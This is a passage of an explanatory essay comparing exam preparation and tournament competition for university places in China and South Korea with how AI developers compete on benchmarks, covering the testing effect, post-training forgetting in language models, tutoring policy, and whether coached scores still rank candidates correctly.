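| Time until the final test | Read twice | Read once, then tested |
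|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread a passage did better on a test a few minutes later, but those who practised recalling it remembered more in the longer term. In a second experiment, one group read a passage in four study periods, and another read it in one period and then took three tests. A week later, the group that had only read remembered 40% of the passage and the tested group 61%, although the first had read it about 14 times and the second only three or four. The students who only read had been more confident that they would remember it.

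Later research has confirmed this finding, which psychologists call the testing effect. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, a 2025 review, cites pooled estimates of about half a standard deviation, both overall and in real classrooms. The estimate was 0.4 standard deviations when students had to apply what they had learned to new situations.

A student who works through past gaokao papers from memory probably benefits in this way. But the students in the experiments faced no consequences for their answers, so the results support frequent testing, not high stakes. High stakes might even reduce the benefit. *Working Memory and Instructional Fit* describes research in which repeated testing helped less when students had both high test anxiety and low working memory, and it recommends low-stakes quizzes. A high-stakes examination mainly gives students a reason to practice.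 If so, they might practice less once it is over.

### Engineering students in four countries

The best evidence on what happens after the gaokao comes from a 2021 study in Nature Human Behaviour by Prashant Loyalka of Stanford University and colleagues. They tested more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering students in nationally representative samples from China, India and Russia, which together produce about half of the world's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

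Students took tests in mathematics, physics and critical thinking. ETS, which also runs the GRE, developed the critical thinking test. According to SCCEI's *University Education in China*, it measured whether students could make valid arguments, evaluate evidence, work out what follows from a claim and tell causation from explanation. ETS also supplied American students' results on this test, but there were no American results for mathematics or physics.

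Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov (2021), in *STEM Student Learning across Countries*, summarize the findings.

| | Critical thinking at entry | Critical thinking by the end of university | Mathematics and physics over the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About level with the United States | No gain, or a loss | No gain, or a loss |
| United States | About level with China | Gains | No data |
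| Russia | Below China, above India | No gain, or a loss | Gains in mathematics |
| India | Lowest | No gain, or a loss | Gains in both |

Chinese students also started university well ahead of Indian and Russian students in mathematics and physics, but had lost much of that lead two years later. In critical thinking, students in all three countries changed little in the first two years and got worse in the last two, while Americans made large gains in those years. By their final year, Chinese students were far behind the Americans.

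Elite universities admitted better students but did not improve their skills faster than other universities did. First-years at ordinary Chinese universities were better at critical thinking than first-years at elite Indian ones, but that gap had closed by the fourth year. Men and women made similar progress in critical thinking over the first two years, but Chinese women finished university behind Chinese men. In mathematics, women gained more than men in all three countries.

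Stanford News' *Incentives key to China’s effort to upgrade higher education, Stanford expert says* reports that a 2014 pilot study had put Chinese first-years even further ahead, about three years beyond Americans in critical thinking. The larger study found the two groups level, so the pilot probably exaggerated the Chinese lead. Both studies found that progress stopped at university.

Other research gives mixed support. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (Qu, Chang and Fan, 2026) combined 79 studies that had used a different test, with 8,860 participants, and found no significant difference in scores by year of study. This fits stagnation better than decline, but it is a weak check because most such comparisons involve different students in different years, and the individual studies the paper describes disagree. One found that scores rose from the first year to the third,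 while another found that second-years did worse than first-years.

The American gains are also less certain than they look. *Are Fourth-Year College Students Better Critical Thinkers than Their First-Year Peers?* (Liu, Roohr and colleagues, 2021) reports that they are not much better. If American students improve only slightly at university, China's stagnation is less unusual, but its lost lead over India and Russia in mathematics and physics would still need explaining.

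### Why progress stopped

Researchers have suggested four explanations for the Chinese results.

- **Exhaustion:** Loyalka told a reporter for The New York Times' *Study Finds Chinese Students Excel in Critical Thinking. Until College* that students are worn out by the time they reach university.
- **Near-guaranteed graduation:** Chinese universities rarely fail anyone. Employers look mainly at which university a graduate attended, so students have little reason to do well once they are in, as Loyalka explained in Times Higher Education's *Many science courses ‘fail to improve critical thinking’* (2021).
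- **Weak teaching:** Universities reward professors for research more than for teaching. One student compared lectures to listening to someone read out of a book.
- **Low effort on the test:** The results did not count, and older students may have cared less about them than new ones.

Exhaustion does not fit the timing very well. Students should be most tired soon after the gaokao, yet Chinese first-years did well on a long test that earned them nothing. Their critical thinking then held steady for two years and declined in the last two, when they had had plenty of time to recover. Exhaustion might still have slowed their progress in mathematics and physics in the first two years. Critical thinking also declined in India and Russia, so that decline, at least, can occur without the gaokao.

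Declining effort on the test cannot fully explain the results for the first two years, because it should have lowered every score. Times Higher Education reports that critical thinking rose slightly in that period, while Chinese students' mathematics and physics did not improve or got worse. Low effort could still have hidden some real progress. The last two years cannot be checked in this way, because the mathematics and physics results cover only the first two, so older students may simply have stopped trying.

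The data don't show whether students stagnate because graduation is nearly guaranteed or because teaching is weak, since both conditions are common across Chinese universities and either could explain the stagnation. Students at elite universities learned no faster, even though those universities have more money. This doesn't rule out weak teaching, because elite universities may reward research even more than others do and so teach no better. A cleaner test would let some universities, chosen at random, fail students who had not learned the material, while leaving the teaching unchanged.

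Figures on study time suggest that both explanations matter. SCCEI, citing Jia and Li's book, reports that students average 45 hours a week in class and 27 hours studying before university, and about half as much afterwards. Such a large drop, from 72 hours to roughly 36, is to be expected when an incentive disappears. But 36 hours is still a full working week, and students who put in that much time should learn something if the teaching is any good.

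The first-year results in critical thinking are hard to reconcile with the common assumption that years of preparing for the gaokao leave students able to recite facts but unable to reason. Chinese students' progress stopped only after the examination was over. Qu and colleagues also cite a study in which 6,845 Chinese high school students outscored American college students on an ETS critical thinking test.

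This does not prove that the gaokao made them better thinkers. The examination had already selected the engineering students, and the study does not cover those who did not get in. The students who did might also have reached the same level with less preparation. In an interview with Peng (*Hongbin Li*, 2025), Hongbin Li describes Chinese schooling as more a way of selecting people than of educating them. But he thinks that students learn something from 12 years of hard work, and he sees no concrete evidence that the system kills creativity.

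The examination could still partly explain what happens later. A student who has studied for 12 years to pass one test may never have found another reason to study. An engineering student in Beijing told The New York Times that, for most students, exams were the only thing that drove them to study. But students who liked learning might also study less if nobody checked their work and a diploma was certain. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to compare Chinese students with students who had faced less examination pressure at school but attended equally lax universities.

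### What later training does to a model

An AI model has no equivalent to losing interest in study. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it will do about as well on the same benchmark a year later. It also doesn't benefit from the testing effect, because running a benchmark doesn't change the model unless the developer uses the results for further training.

But after pretraining, developers usually put a model through several more stages, called post-training, to make it follow instructions, reason through problems or specialize in a field. Each stage can cause some of the forgetting described earlier, and researchers have recently tried to measure how much.

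Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that average scores can hide losses. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after a stage of training may have lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 others. They therefore compare results question by question and count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before the training and wrong after.

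On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are just luck. If a is the model's accuracy before training, b its accuracy after, and k the number of options, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first part estimates how many questions the model had guessed correctly. In the example, with four options per question, chance accounts for 0.3 / 3 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 of the 10 lost answers. The other seven count as forgetting.

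The team applied this method to almost 30 combinations of models and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, much less than earlier research on training models in sequence would suggest, and it tended to be lower in larger models. Training a general model further on computer code or mathematics caused some forgetting across most subjects and rarely improved anything outside the specialty. Training general models to reason greatly improved their mathematics and logic and caused little forgetting overall, but noticeably reduced their knowledge of culture. A mathematics model from the Qwen family was an exception, with severe forgetting in many areas.

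These benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning. *CapTrack* (2026) measured a wider range of abilities in models after post-training on legal or medical material. The largest losses were in robustness and default behavior, not factual knowledge. Instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, caused the most forgetting. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, caused little.

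A reinforcement learning method also caused little forgetting on average, though some models became noticeably worse at following required formats and procedures. This agrees with the earlier finding that imitation did more damage than reinforcement learning when models trained on mathematics. Harmon and colleagues, however, found similar forgetting from both methods in reasoning training. They compared models that companies had already released, which differ in many other ways, so their study could not isolate the effect of the training method.

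A model that gives a wrong answer after training may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialized in programming might answer a question about an American president and then carry on writing code, which made its answer hard to extract. Showing it a few examples of the expected format helped. This is a little like the problem of effort in the Chinese study, where a score can also fall while the skill remains. Researchers can check whether a model still has the skill by trying many prompts on the same day, but they cannot easily find out how hard a student tried.

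Working toward a broad test can build real skill, and this is the part of the human pattern most likely to carry over to models. The way students suddenly stop studying after the test does not carry over, because it depends on their response to incentives. Models can lose skills later because new training interferes with old, whereas students can stagnate simply by doing less.

Developers, however, do respond to incentives. While a benchmark appears in release reports, they have good reason to notice if a new model does worse on it. Once they move on to harder tests, as many have with MMLU, that reason largely disappears, and later training could erode the old skill without anyone noticing. Nobody has shown that this happens often. It would be easy to check, because a model that had become worse would still score lower on the old benchmark, even if the benchmark no longer separates the best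 models.

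## Cramming as competition for rank

A student who studies harder usually learns something, but a university with 1,000 places admits 1,000 students however hard they all study. When admission depends on rank, an extra hour of tutoring can improve one child's chances only by worsening another's. Each family may be right to pay for that hour, even though the families as a group would be better off if none did. Economists call a contest that rewards rank rather than absolute score a tournament.

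### A contest between two equal students

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) sets out the standard model of competition for rank. The model was meant for company careers, where vice-presidents compete to become president, but it also fits examinations. Two contestants each choose how much effort to make. Each contestant's result is that effort plus luck, and the better result wins the prize, however small the margin.

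Let e be a contestant's effort, c(e) its cost, and W the prize gap, which is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. Two equal contestants make the same choice, and it satisfies

c′(e) = W × g(0)

Here c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, and g(0) measures how much that extra effort raises a contestant's chance of winning when the contestants are evenly matched.

Suppose the cost is e²/2, so that c′(e) = e. If W is 100 and g(0) is 0.05, each contestant exerts an effort of 5, at a cost of 12.5. Because their efforts are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if neither had made any effort.

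But neither can safely stop. The table assumes that the loser gets nothing and that each unit of effort shifts the odds by 5 percentage points.

| A student's effort | The rival's effort | Student's chance of winning | Expected prize minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 75% | 62.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 25% | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 37.5 |

Whatever the rival does, the student does better by working. Both therefore work, and both end up with 37.5 instead of 50.

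Doubling the prize gap to 200 raises each contestant's effort to 10 and the cost of that effort to 50, but the odds of winning stay even. The cost is then half of the expected prize, up from a quarter. With a gap of 400, it would equal the entire expected prize.

Students study less in this model when luck plays a larger part, because an extra hour of study is less likely to decide the result. If g(0) were half as large, each student's effort would be only 2.5. A more precise examination is fairer, but it also gives candidates more reason to cram. A student who is far ahead or far behind has less reason to cram, so in a large examination the pressure should be greatest near an important cutoff.

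### When the effort is worth having

In Lazear and Rosen's own version, effort is an investment in skill, and each unit of skill produces something of value. Competition for workers pushes firms to set the prize gap where the cost of the last unit of effort equals the value of what it produces. If a firm set too wide a gap, its workers would invest too much, and they would leave for a firm with a narrower one.

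In the example, a gap of 100 would be right if each unit of effort taught the student skills worth 5. Each student would then gain skills worth 25 at a cost of 12.5. If each unit taught skills worth 2.5, the benefit would only equal the cost, and if it taught nothing, all the effort would be wasted. Too large a prize can also cancel the benefit of real learning: with a gap of 200 and learning worth 5 per unit, each student would gain skills worth 50 at a cost of 50.

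Nothing comparable limits the prize gap in the gaokao. Universities do not attract students by offering a smaller reward for getting in, and few students can avoid the contest by moving abroad.

Effort might still be useful for selection even if it teaches little. Ruixue Jia, one of the economists behind *The Highest Exam*, told the Sinica podcast that the gaokao's primary function is to select people for intelligence and diligence, which requires it to be difficult. Long hours of study reveal diligence, but if every student studies twice as long, the ranking stays about the same and universities learn nothing more. If only wealthier families can afford more preparation, the ranking becomes a worse guide to both intelligence and diligence.

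### Jia and Li's account of the gaokao

Jia and Hongbin Li describe Chinese education as a "centralized, hierarchical tournament." It is centralized because the state sets the quotas and cutoffs, and hierarchical because each round decides who can enter the next. According to SCCEI, students have almost no chance of reaching Peking or Tsinghua University unless they attend one of the top 10% of high schools in their province. Those high schools want top scorers from elite middle schools, which want top scorers from elementary schools.

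The competition therefore affects where families live. A 550-square-foot apartment near a prestigious Beijing elementary school can cost $1.2 million, and families outside a sought-after district may pay as much as $75,000 to get a child in. This money mostly buys an advantage over other families, because higher apartment prices do not add seats to the school.

Besides the higher income described earlier, graduates of elite universities are 33% more likely to get a state-sector job, which can bring subsidized housing, good healthcare and school places for their children. *Review of The highest exam* (Ren, 2026) reports the book's finding that scoring one point above an elite college's cutoff leads to 40% higher wages. Students just above and just below the cutoff are nearly the same in ability and preparation, so the higher wages come from which side they landed on. The study of engineering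 students found that elite universities did not improve skills any faster than other universities, which suggests that better teaching does not explain the premium.

Ren adds that the book, citing twin studies, attributes 70% of the financial return to education in China to selection and the rest to what students learn. If that is roughly right, most of the prize gap is a reward for rank, and it makes sense for families to spend heavily to obtain a higher rank.

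The average family spends 17% of its income on education, but poorer families spend a much larger share. *The Burden of Education Costs in China* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a nationally representative household survey and found that the richest quarter of families spend 10.6% of their income on education and the poorest quarter 56.8%. A family with 10% more income than another spends only about 3% more on education, so poorer families seem to treat this spending as a necessity.

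These figures can easily make families' spending on cramming look higher than it is. Tutoring and extracurricular activities account for only 12% of the total, or about 2% of the average family's income, while school costs such as tuition, food and accommodation account for 73%. The survey also includes families with children already at university, who cost the most. Some school costs are part of the competition, such as fees for getting into a preferred school, but a college student's rent is not. On the other hand, the figures leave out students' time, which may be a greater burden than any of the spending.

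The comparison with other countries also needs care, because Hu and colleagues had no income data for them and compared education's share of all household spending instead. That share was 7.9% in China, 5.3% in South Korea, and 1% to 2% in Japan, Mexico and the United States.

Ren objects that calling the system an obsession or a zero-sum tournament makes it sound like an illness, when families are responding to the opportunities they have. The book's own figures show that the richest fifth of Chinese families have 2.3 times as much access to elite colleges as the poorest fifth, compared with 11 times in the United States. The point about fairness is reasonable, but it does not contradict the tournament model, because a wasteful contest can still distribute places more equally than a less wasteful method.

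Competition for college places has continued even though there are many more of them. The share of Chinese people aged 18 to 24 attending college has grown from 1% in 1977 to 67%. Someone who would once have had no place is much better off, but places at the top universities are still scarce, and many families are competing for those.

### Tutoring and repeat candidates in South Korea

South Korean families spent a record 29.2 trillion won (about $20 billion) on private lessons in 2024, even though there were 80,000 fewer students than the year before (Choi, 2025, *Private education spending hits record high in South Korea*). Spending fell to 27.5 trillion won in 2025, the first decline in eight years, according to The Financial News' *Ministry says "private education spending has begun to fall"* (2026).

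| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, in won | 29.2 trillion | 27.5 trillion |
| Students taking private lessons | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| Monthly spending per participating student | 592,000 | 604,000 |
| Monthly spending per student, households earning 8 million a month or more | 676,000 | 662,000 |
| Monthly spending per student, households earning under 3 million a month | 205,000 | 192,000 |

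The education ministry presented the fall as a success for its policies. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations called it an illusion, arguing that families had run out of money after slow growth and high prices.

The figures support the federation's view, though not conclusively. Falling participation accounts for most of the decline, and a drop of about 2% in the number of students accounts for most of the rest. Participation fell by 5.3 percentage points among low-income students and 2.6 among high-income students, as one would expect if cost were driving families out. Those who stayed in paid 2% more, slightly less than inflation. Spending by students in the last two years of high school, who are closest to the CSAT, rose by more than 3%. If competition had eased, these students should have been among the first to cut back.

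The official figures also leave out people who have finished school and are preparing to retake the CSAT. The Asia Business Daily's *Proportion of Repeat CSAT Takers Rises by 11.4% Over 10 Years* reports that graduates made up 23.3% of test takers for 2016 admission and 34.7% for 2025 admission.

Much of this increase comes from a fall in the number of school-leavers. Graduates taking the test rose from 136,000 to 160,000, while current students fell from roughly 450,000 to 300,000. If the number of current students had not changed, the graduates' share would have risen only to about 26%. Even so, the number of repeat candidates rose while year groups were shrinking, when one might have expected it to fall.

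The newspaper lists several possible causes, including more university places awarded on CSAT scores, uncertainty after the government removed the hardest "killer questions," and a large increase in medical school places. Edaily's *올 수능 N수생이 변수…“선택형 시험 마지막”에 졸업생 대거 가세* (2026) explains that graduates returned in large numbers in 2026 because it was the last year of the current format, with its choice of elective subjects. The roughly 196,000 repeat candidates were about 36% of all applicants, and 16,000 fewer current students applied, according to Ko.

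Repeating the examination is a particularly wasteful way to compete for rank. A candidate who gains a medical school place on a second attempt displaces someone else, who may then spend another year trying. The numbers of places and doctors stay the same. The first candidate may learn some more mathematics in the extra year, but has already studied the syllabus once and could have been at university or in a job.

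### What tutoring does to scores

Tutored and untutored students differ in many ways, so comparing their scores is weak evidence of what tutoring does. Some parents hire tutors because a child is struggling, and others because they are ambitious for a child who is already doing well. Studies that try to correct for these differences suggest that tutoring helps somewhat. In China, Guo and colleagues (2020) found a positive effect on academic performance. Ryu and Kang (2013) found that spending on tutoring had at most a modest effect among South Korean middle school students.

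But even a reliable estimate of tutoring's effect on one student would not show what happens when everyone has a tutor. A 10-point gain moves a student up the ranking if other students' scores stay the same, but not if everyone gains 10 points. In that case, the value of the spending depends on whether the gain reflects skill or score inflation, and examination results alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

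### China's "double reduction" policy

In July 2021 the Chinese government tried to limit this competition with its "double reduction" policy, which aimed to cut homework and private tutoring, mainly in grades 1 to 9. The most detailed account is *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026).

Schools could not set homework in grades 1 and 2, but could set up to an hour a day in grades 3 to 6 and up to 90 minutes a day in grades 7 to 9. The government also asked schools to offer activities and homework help until parents finished work.

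The rules for companies that tutored these children in school subjects were much harsher:

- Local authorities stopped issuing licenses, and existing companies had to become non-profit.
- Companies could not teach at weekends or during holidays, or in person after 8:30 p.m. on weekdays.
- They could not advertise, set homework or raise money on financial markets.
- They could charge for at most three months at a time, or 5,000 yuan.

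The policy exempted art, music and sports lessons, and largely exempted tutoring in senior high school, the last three years before the gaokao. In March 2025, more than 6,000 companies still tutored senior high students, and more than 2,000 of them were for-profit. The policy therefore mostly restricted tutoring in the earlier stages of the competition and left the final stage alone.

Share prices of the leading tutoring companies fell by about 60% on the day of the announcement. Revenue at TAL Education, one of the largest, fell by 76.8% in the following financial year. After a year, the number of registered tutoring institutions had fallen by more than 90%, according to the education ministry.

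Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, compared cities with more and fewer school-age children and estimated the wider losses at more than three million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in tax revenue over 18 months. Arts and sports providers, which the policy encouraged, also shrank, partly because their owners often owned tutoring businesses too.

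The teaching itself may not have stopped. Liu and colleagues also counted tutoring institutions on a popular Chinese map service and found little reduction in their number. Some listings may have been out of date, or some companies may have kept operating under another description.

### Where the demand for tutoring went

Liu and colleagues surveyed 10,120 mothers in late 2023 and asked about each year since 2019. They measured how strictly each city enforced the policy by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned measures such as inspections, undercover visits and blacklists. They then looked at changes for each child over time and compared those changes between stricter and more lenient cities.

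Compared with the most lenient cities, children in stricter cities became 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to have tutoring, and their families spent 18% to 62% more on it. Most of the increase was in individual tutoring, which officials find harder to detect than classes. Parents also spent 7 to 20 more minutes a week helping with schoolwork.

Families in the poorest quarter spent considerably more time helping their children instead of buying more tutoring, but the children still fell in their class rankings. Across all families, the policy had no average effect on rankings. This doesn't show whether children learned more or less because, as in the two-student contest, nobody's rank changes if the whole class improves or gets worse together. For the same reason, the poorest children may have learned just as much as before while others learned more.

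Other evidence contradicts the finding that tutoring increased. In a 2019 household survey, Yi Wei found that 24.4% of elementary and high school students had tutoring in school subjects. By 2023 participation had fallen, according to Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024). High-income families kept access through expensive underground services, and the spending gap between rich and poor widened.

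The decline in overall participation is probably the safer conclusion. Liu and colleagues relied on an online survey of relatively well-educated mothers, who recalled what they had done up to four years earlier. Underground tutoring may also partly drive their measure of enforcement, because a city with a lot of it gives officials more to inspect and journalists more to write about. The researchers found similar trends in strict and lenient cities before the policy, but they had only two earlier years of data, one of them disrupted by Covid-19.

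The studies agree much more about inequality. *Parental heuristics and demand for private tutoring* (2025) also found that some parents kept buying tutoring through hidden channels at higher prices. In The Star's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs* (2023), a Shanghai mother said her daughter's small classes had cost about 20,000 yuan a year. When they closed, she hired a home tutor for nearly 2,000 yuan a week. At that rate, ten weeks of tutoring would cost about as much as a year of the old classes. Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026) describes middle-class families who cannot afford the premium options but fear falling behind without them.

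The tournament model helps explain this. The policy made one form of effort more expensive but did not reduce the prize gap. Suppose it makes effort four times as costly for one of the two equal students, while the other's family can still easily afford a tutor. The first student's effort falls from 5 to 1.25, and their chance of winning from 50% to about 31%. The total cost of the contest also falls, from 25 to about 16. A ban can therefore both reduce waste and make the result less fair. Halving the prize gap instead would cut both students' effort to 2.5 and leave their odds equal, but China would have to make much less depend on which university a person attended.

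### AI developers as contestants

AI developers also compete for rank, in published comparisons of benchmark scores. Lazear and Rosen argue that paying by rank makes sense when it is easier to see who did better than to measure what each contestant produced, which may explain why these rankings matter so much. A company has to run a long trial to learn how much money a model would save it, but it can look up a ranking in a minute.

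When several models have similar scores, a small gain can move one of them up several places. Developers then have a strong reason to pursue that gain, even if customers would never notice the difference. Some of their methods raise a developer's rank without improving the model, such as testing many versions and publishing only the best result.

Competition among model developers differs from the gaokao because customers benefit when every model improves, even if the ranking stays the same, whereas better-prepared candidates do not increase the number of university places. Customers also keep using a model after they choose it and can switch if it disappoints them, so developers have more reason to build real ability than gaokao candidates, who are judged once.

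### The market in training tasks

AI developers have their own equivalent of the tutoring industry. They pay specialist companies for tasks written by experts, such as a legal question with a detailed marking scheme. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice. An environment might contain a copy of an online store or an accounting program, and an automatic check on whether the model completed its task. This check provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

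The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade tasks, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Both figures are more than a year old, and the first was only under discussion, so neither is a good estimate of developers' current spending.

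The share of this spending that only moves ranks depends largely on what the tasks resemble. A model gains a lasting ability if it learns to do tasks that an accountant based on the tax returns customers need, but the gain may be mostly coaching if the tasks copy the format and automatic checks of a well-known benchmark. Lasting ability and coaching can be hard to separate, as they were when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models extra practice on mathematics problems.

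Spending can be wasteful even when it produces real learning. If five developers each buy a similar set of tax tasks, all five models may learn to do tax returns, but one shared set might have trained them at a fraction of the cost. Chinese families similarly duplicate spending when each hires a tutor to teach one child the same lesson. Training a model has a much larger benefit, though, because every customer can use what it has learned, whereas a year of cramming mostly benefits one student. A task that costs thousands of dollars could therefore be worth buying even if it improves the model only slightly.

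Developers have not published figures showing how much of their spending improves a model's ability and how much only raises its rank. A developer could test this by training two versions of a model, one on all the purchased tasks and one with a random selection of them left out, and comparing both on benchmarks and on real customers' work. If the extra tasks raised benchmark scores but made no difference to customers, the money spent on them would have raised only the model's rank.

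## What a heavily prepared score still predicts

Scores inflated by preparation may exaggerate how much candidates know but still rank them correctly. Whether the ranking is correct depends on how evenly the candidates prepared.

### Level and rank

Suppose Mei, Jun and Lan would score 70, 60 and 50 on a test without preparation. The table shows what happens when preparation adds 15 points to every score, and when it adds 4 points to Mei's, 20 to Jun's and 8 to Lan's.

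| | Skill | Score after equal preparation | Score after unequal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 70 | 85 | 74 |
| Jun | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Lan | 50 | 65 | 58 |

After equal preparation, every score is too high but the order is right. A university with one place would choose Mei, the best candidate. An employer who needed a skill of at least 65 would wrongly accept Jun, whose skill is lower but who scored 75. After unequal preparation, the university would also wrongly choose Jun, because Jun gained 16 more points from preparation than Mei and was only 10 points behind in skill.

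With many candidates, prediction suffers when inflation varies between them, however large or small the average is. If inflation is unrelated to skill, and luck plays no part, the correlation between score and skill is

r = σₛ / √(σₛ² + σᵢ²)

where σₛ is the standard deviation of skill and σᵢ that of inflation. If skill varies by 10 points and inflation by 5, the correlation is 0.89. If both vary by 10, it is 0.71. Adding 15 points to everyone's score leaves the correlation at 1, unless the best candidates reach the maximum and become impossible to tell apart.

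### Gaokao scores and university grades

Bai, Chi and Qian (2013), in *Do College Entrance Examination Scores Predict Undergraduate GPAs?*, compared gaokao scores with later grades at two Chinese universities. The data covered economics and management students who entered one of the country's best universities between 1995 and 2005, and the 2005 entry class in eight majors at a university ranked about 175th.

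At the top university, students who had scored 75 points higher on the gaokao, a tenth of the maximum, earned average grades about 1.9 points higher (out of 100) over four years. At the other university, the difference was 2.2 points for students on the science track and 3.5 for those on the humanities track. These estimates adjust for sex, age, major, home province and other factors.

Gaokao scores predict university grades, but only weakly. At the lower-ranked university, gaokao scores and home province together accounted for 12% of the variation in first-year grades and 2% in third-year grades. These figures understate how well the gaokao predicts grades, because each university admits students from a narrow band of scores. Students with much lower scores enrolled elsewhere or not at all, so nobody knows what grades they would have earned at that university. Statisticians call this restriction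 of range.

Within each university, the gaokao score mainly identified the weaker students. Students in the middle fifth of scores earned grades 3 points higher than those in the bottom fifth at the top university and 4 points higher at the other, but the top fifth earned no higher grades than the middle fifth. A few points can decide who gets into an elite university, yet among admitted students, much larger score differences in the upper half were almost unrelated to grades.

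In the same study, students at the top university who had taken the gaokao only once earned grades 1.7 points higher than repeat candidates with the same score. By the study's estimates, a difference of nearly 70 gaokao points would predict the same gap in grades. The extra year of preparation seems to have raised repeat candidates' scores more than their ability to do well at university. At the other university, where about 40% of students had repeated the examination, the gap was only half a point and could have been due to chance.

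### Does coaching weaken prediction?

Shorter coaching courses seem to reduce a score's predictive value less than an extra year of preparation does. In a 2009 review for an American association of admission counselors, Derek Briggs estimated that coaching raises combined SAT mathematics and reading scores by an average of about 30 points out of 1600, which is too little to change the ranking of many candidates.

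In 1998, Avi Allalouf and Gershon Ben-Shakhar tested whether coaching changes how well Israel's university entrance test predicts academic performance. They randomly assigned people to a coached or an uncoached group. Coaching raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but scores predicted performance equally well in both groups. Forecasts based on coached people's scores were not too optimistic either, which suggests that the course taught something useful besides tricks.

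But a single course of fixed length gives everyone in it roughly the same preparation, while real applicants' preparation varies far more. The leaked GRE questions described earlier are an extreme case, because only some candidates had studied them.

### Returns to elite universities

Earnings are harder to interpret than grades, because a gaokao score can raise a person's pay without measuring anything about them. A high score gets a student into an elite university, and employers may pay more for the university's name.

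The wage gap at elite colleges' cutoffs, described earlier, shows how large this effect can be. Neither ability nor better teaching seems to explain the gap, so it probably comes from signaling (employers treat the college's name as evidence of ability) and from privileges such as useful contacts and easier access to state-sector jobs.

Gaokao scores would therefore correlate with later success even if they measured ability poorly. VoxChina's *Gaokao, Ability, and Occupation Choice* summarizes research by Hongbin Li, which finds that the score predicts success both in paid jobs and in running a firm, though high scorers are less likely to start one. In *Does China's National College Entrance Exam Effectively Evaluate Applicants?*, Hu, Li and Gan also found the score a relatively valid guide to grades and job prospects at one institution. But Bai and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Li and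 Zhang in which gaokao scores no longer predicted employment at graduation once the researchers controlled for university grades.

Family privilege can also matter before admission. In a 2023 study of highly selective American colleges, Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend as middle-class children with the same test scores. Attending raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners but had little effect on average earnings. Admission by gaokao score leaves little room to favor rich applicants over others with the same score.

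### New images for an old benchmark

When computer vision researchers tested image classifiers on new photographs, the models' scores fell but their ranking largely held. ImageNet is a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph, and by 2019 researchers had competed on the same images for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images, using photographs from the same website and a similar period and following the original labeling instructions.

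| Model | Accuracy on original images (rank) | Accuracy on new images (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) |
| NASNet | 82.5% (4) | 72.2% (1) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21) | 67.0% (21) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% (43) | 61.9% (44) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64) | 44.0% (64) |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which the researchers equate to about five years of progress, but the order hardly changed. A simple line fitted the results:

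new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A ten-point improvement on the original images therefore meant an improvement of about 11 points on the new ones. The later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones if researchers had been fitting them to the particular images in the test.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The drop is therefore weak evidence of the kind of score inflation seen in the American school district, but someone who expected 83% accuracy on new photographs would still have been disappointed.

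### Why language models are harder to rank

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes from such results that the most useful thing a benchmark produces is its ranking of models, because rankings often carry over from one dataset to another and accuracy rarely does. He cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with messy images from the web to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible. The main models of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on ImageNot, finished in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

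Statistical theory gave little reason to expect this. According to the theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away, but they put them online. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," a phrase that Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) also quotes.

ImageNet models mostly learned from the same training images, so they were about equally prepared. But language model developers choose their own training data and seldom disclose it. Hardt writes that a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test," like Jun in the example.

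Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much this matters by comparing the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.52, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. They then gave every model the same practice for each benchmark before testing it, extending the earlier work on training on the test task. Average agreement rose to about 88% of pairs, a τ of 0.76, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

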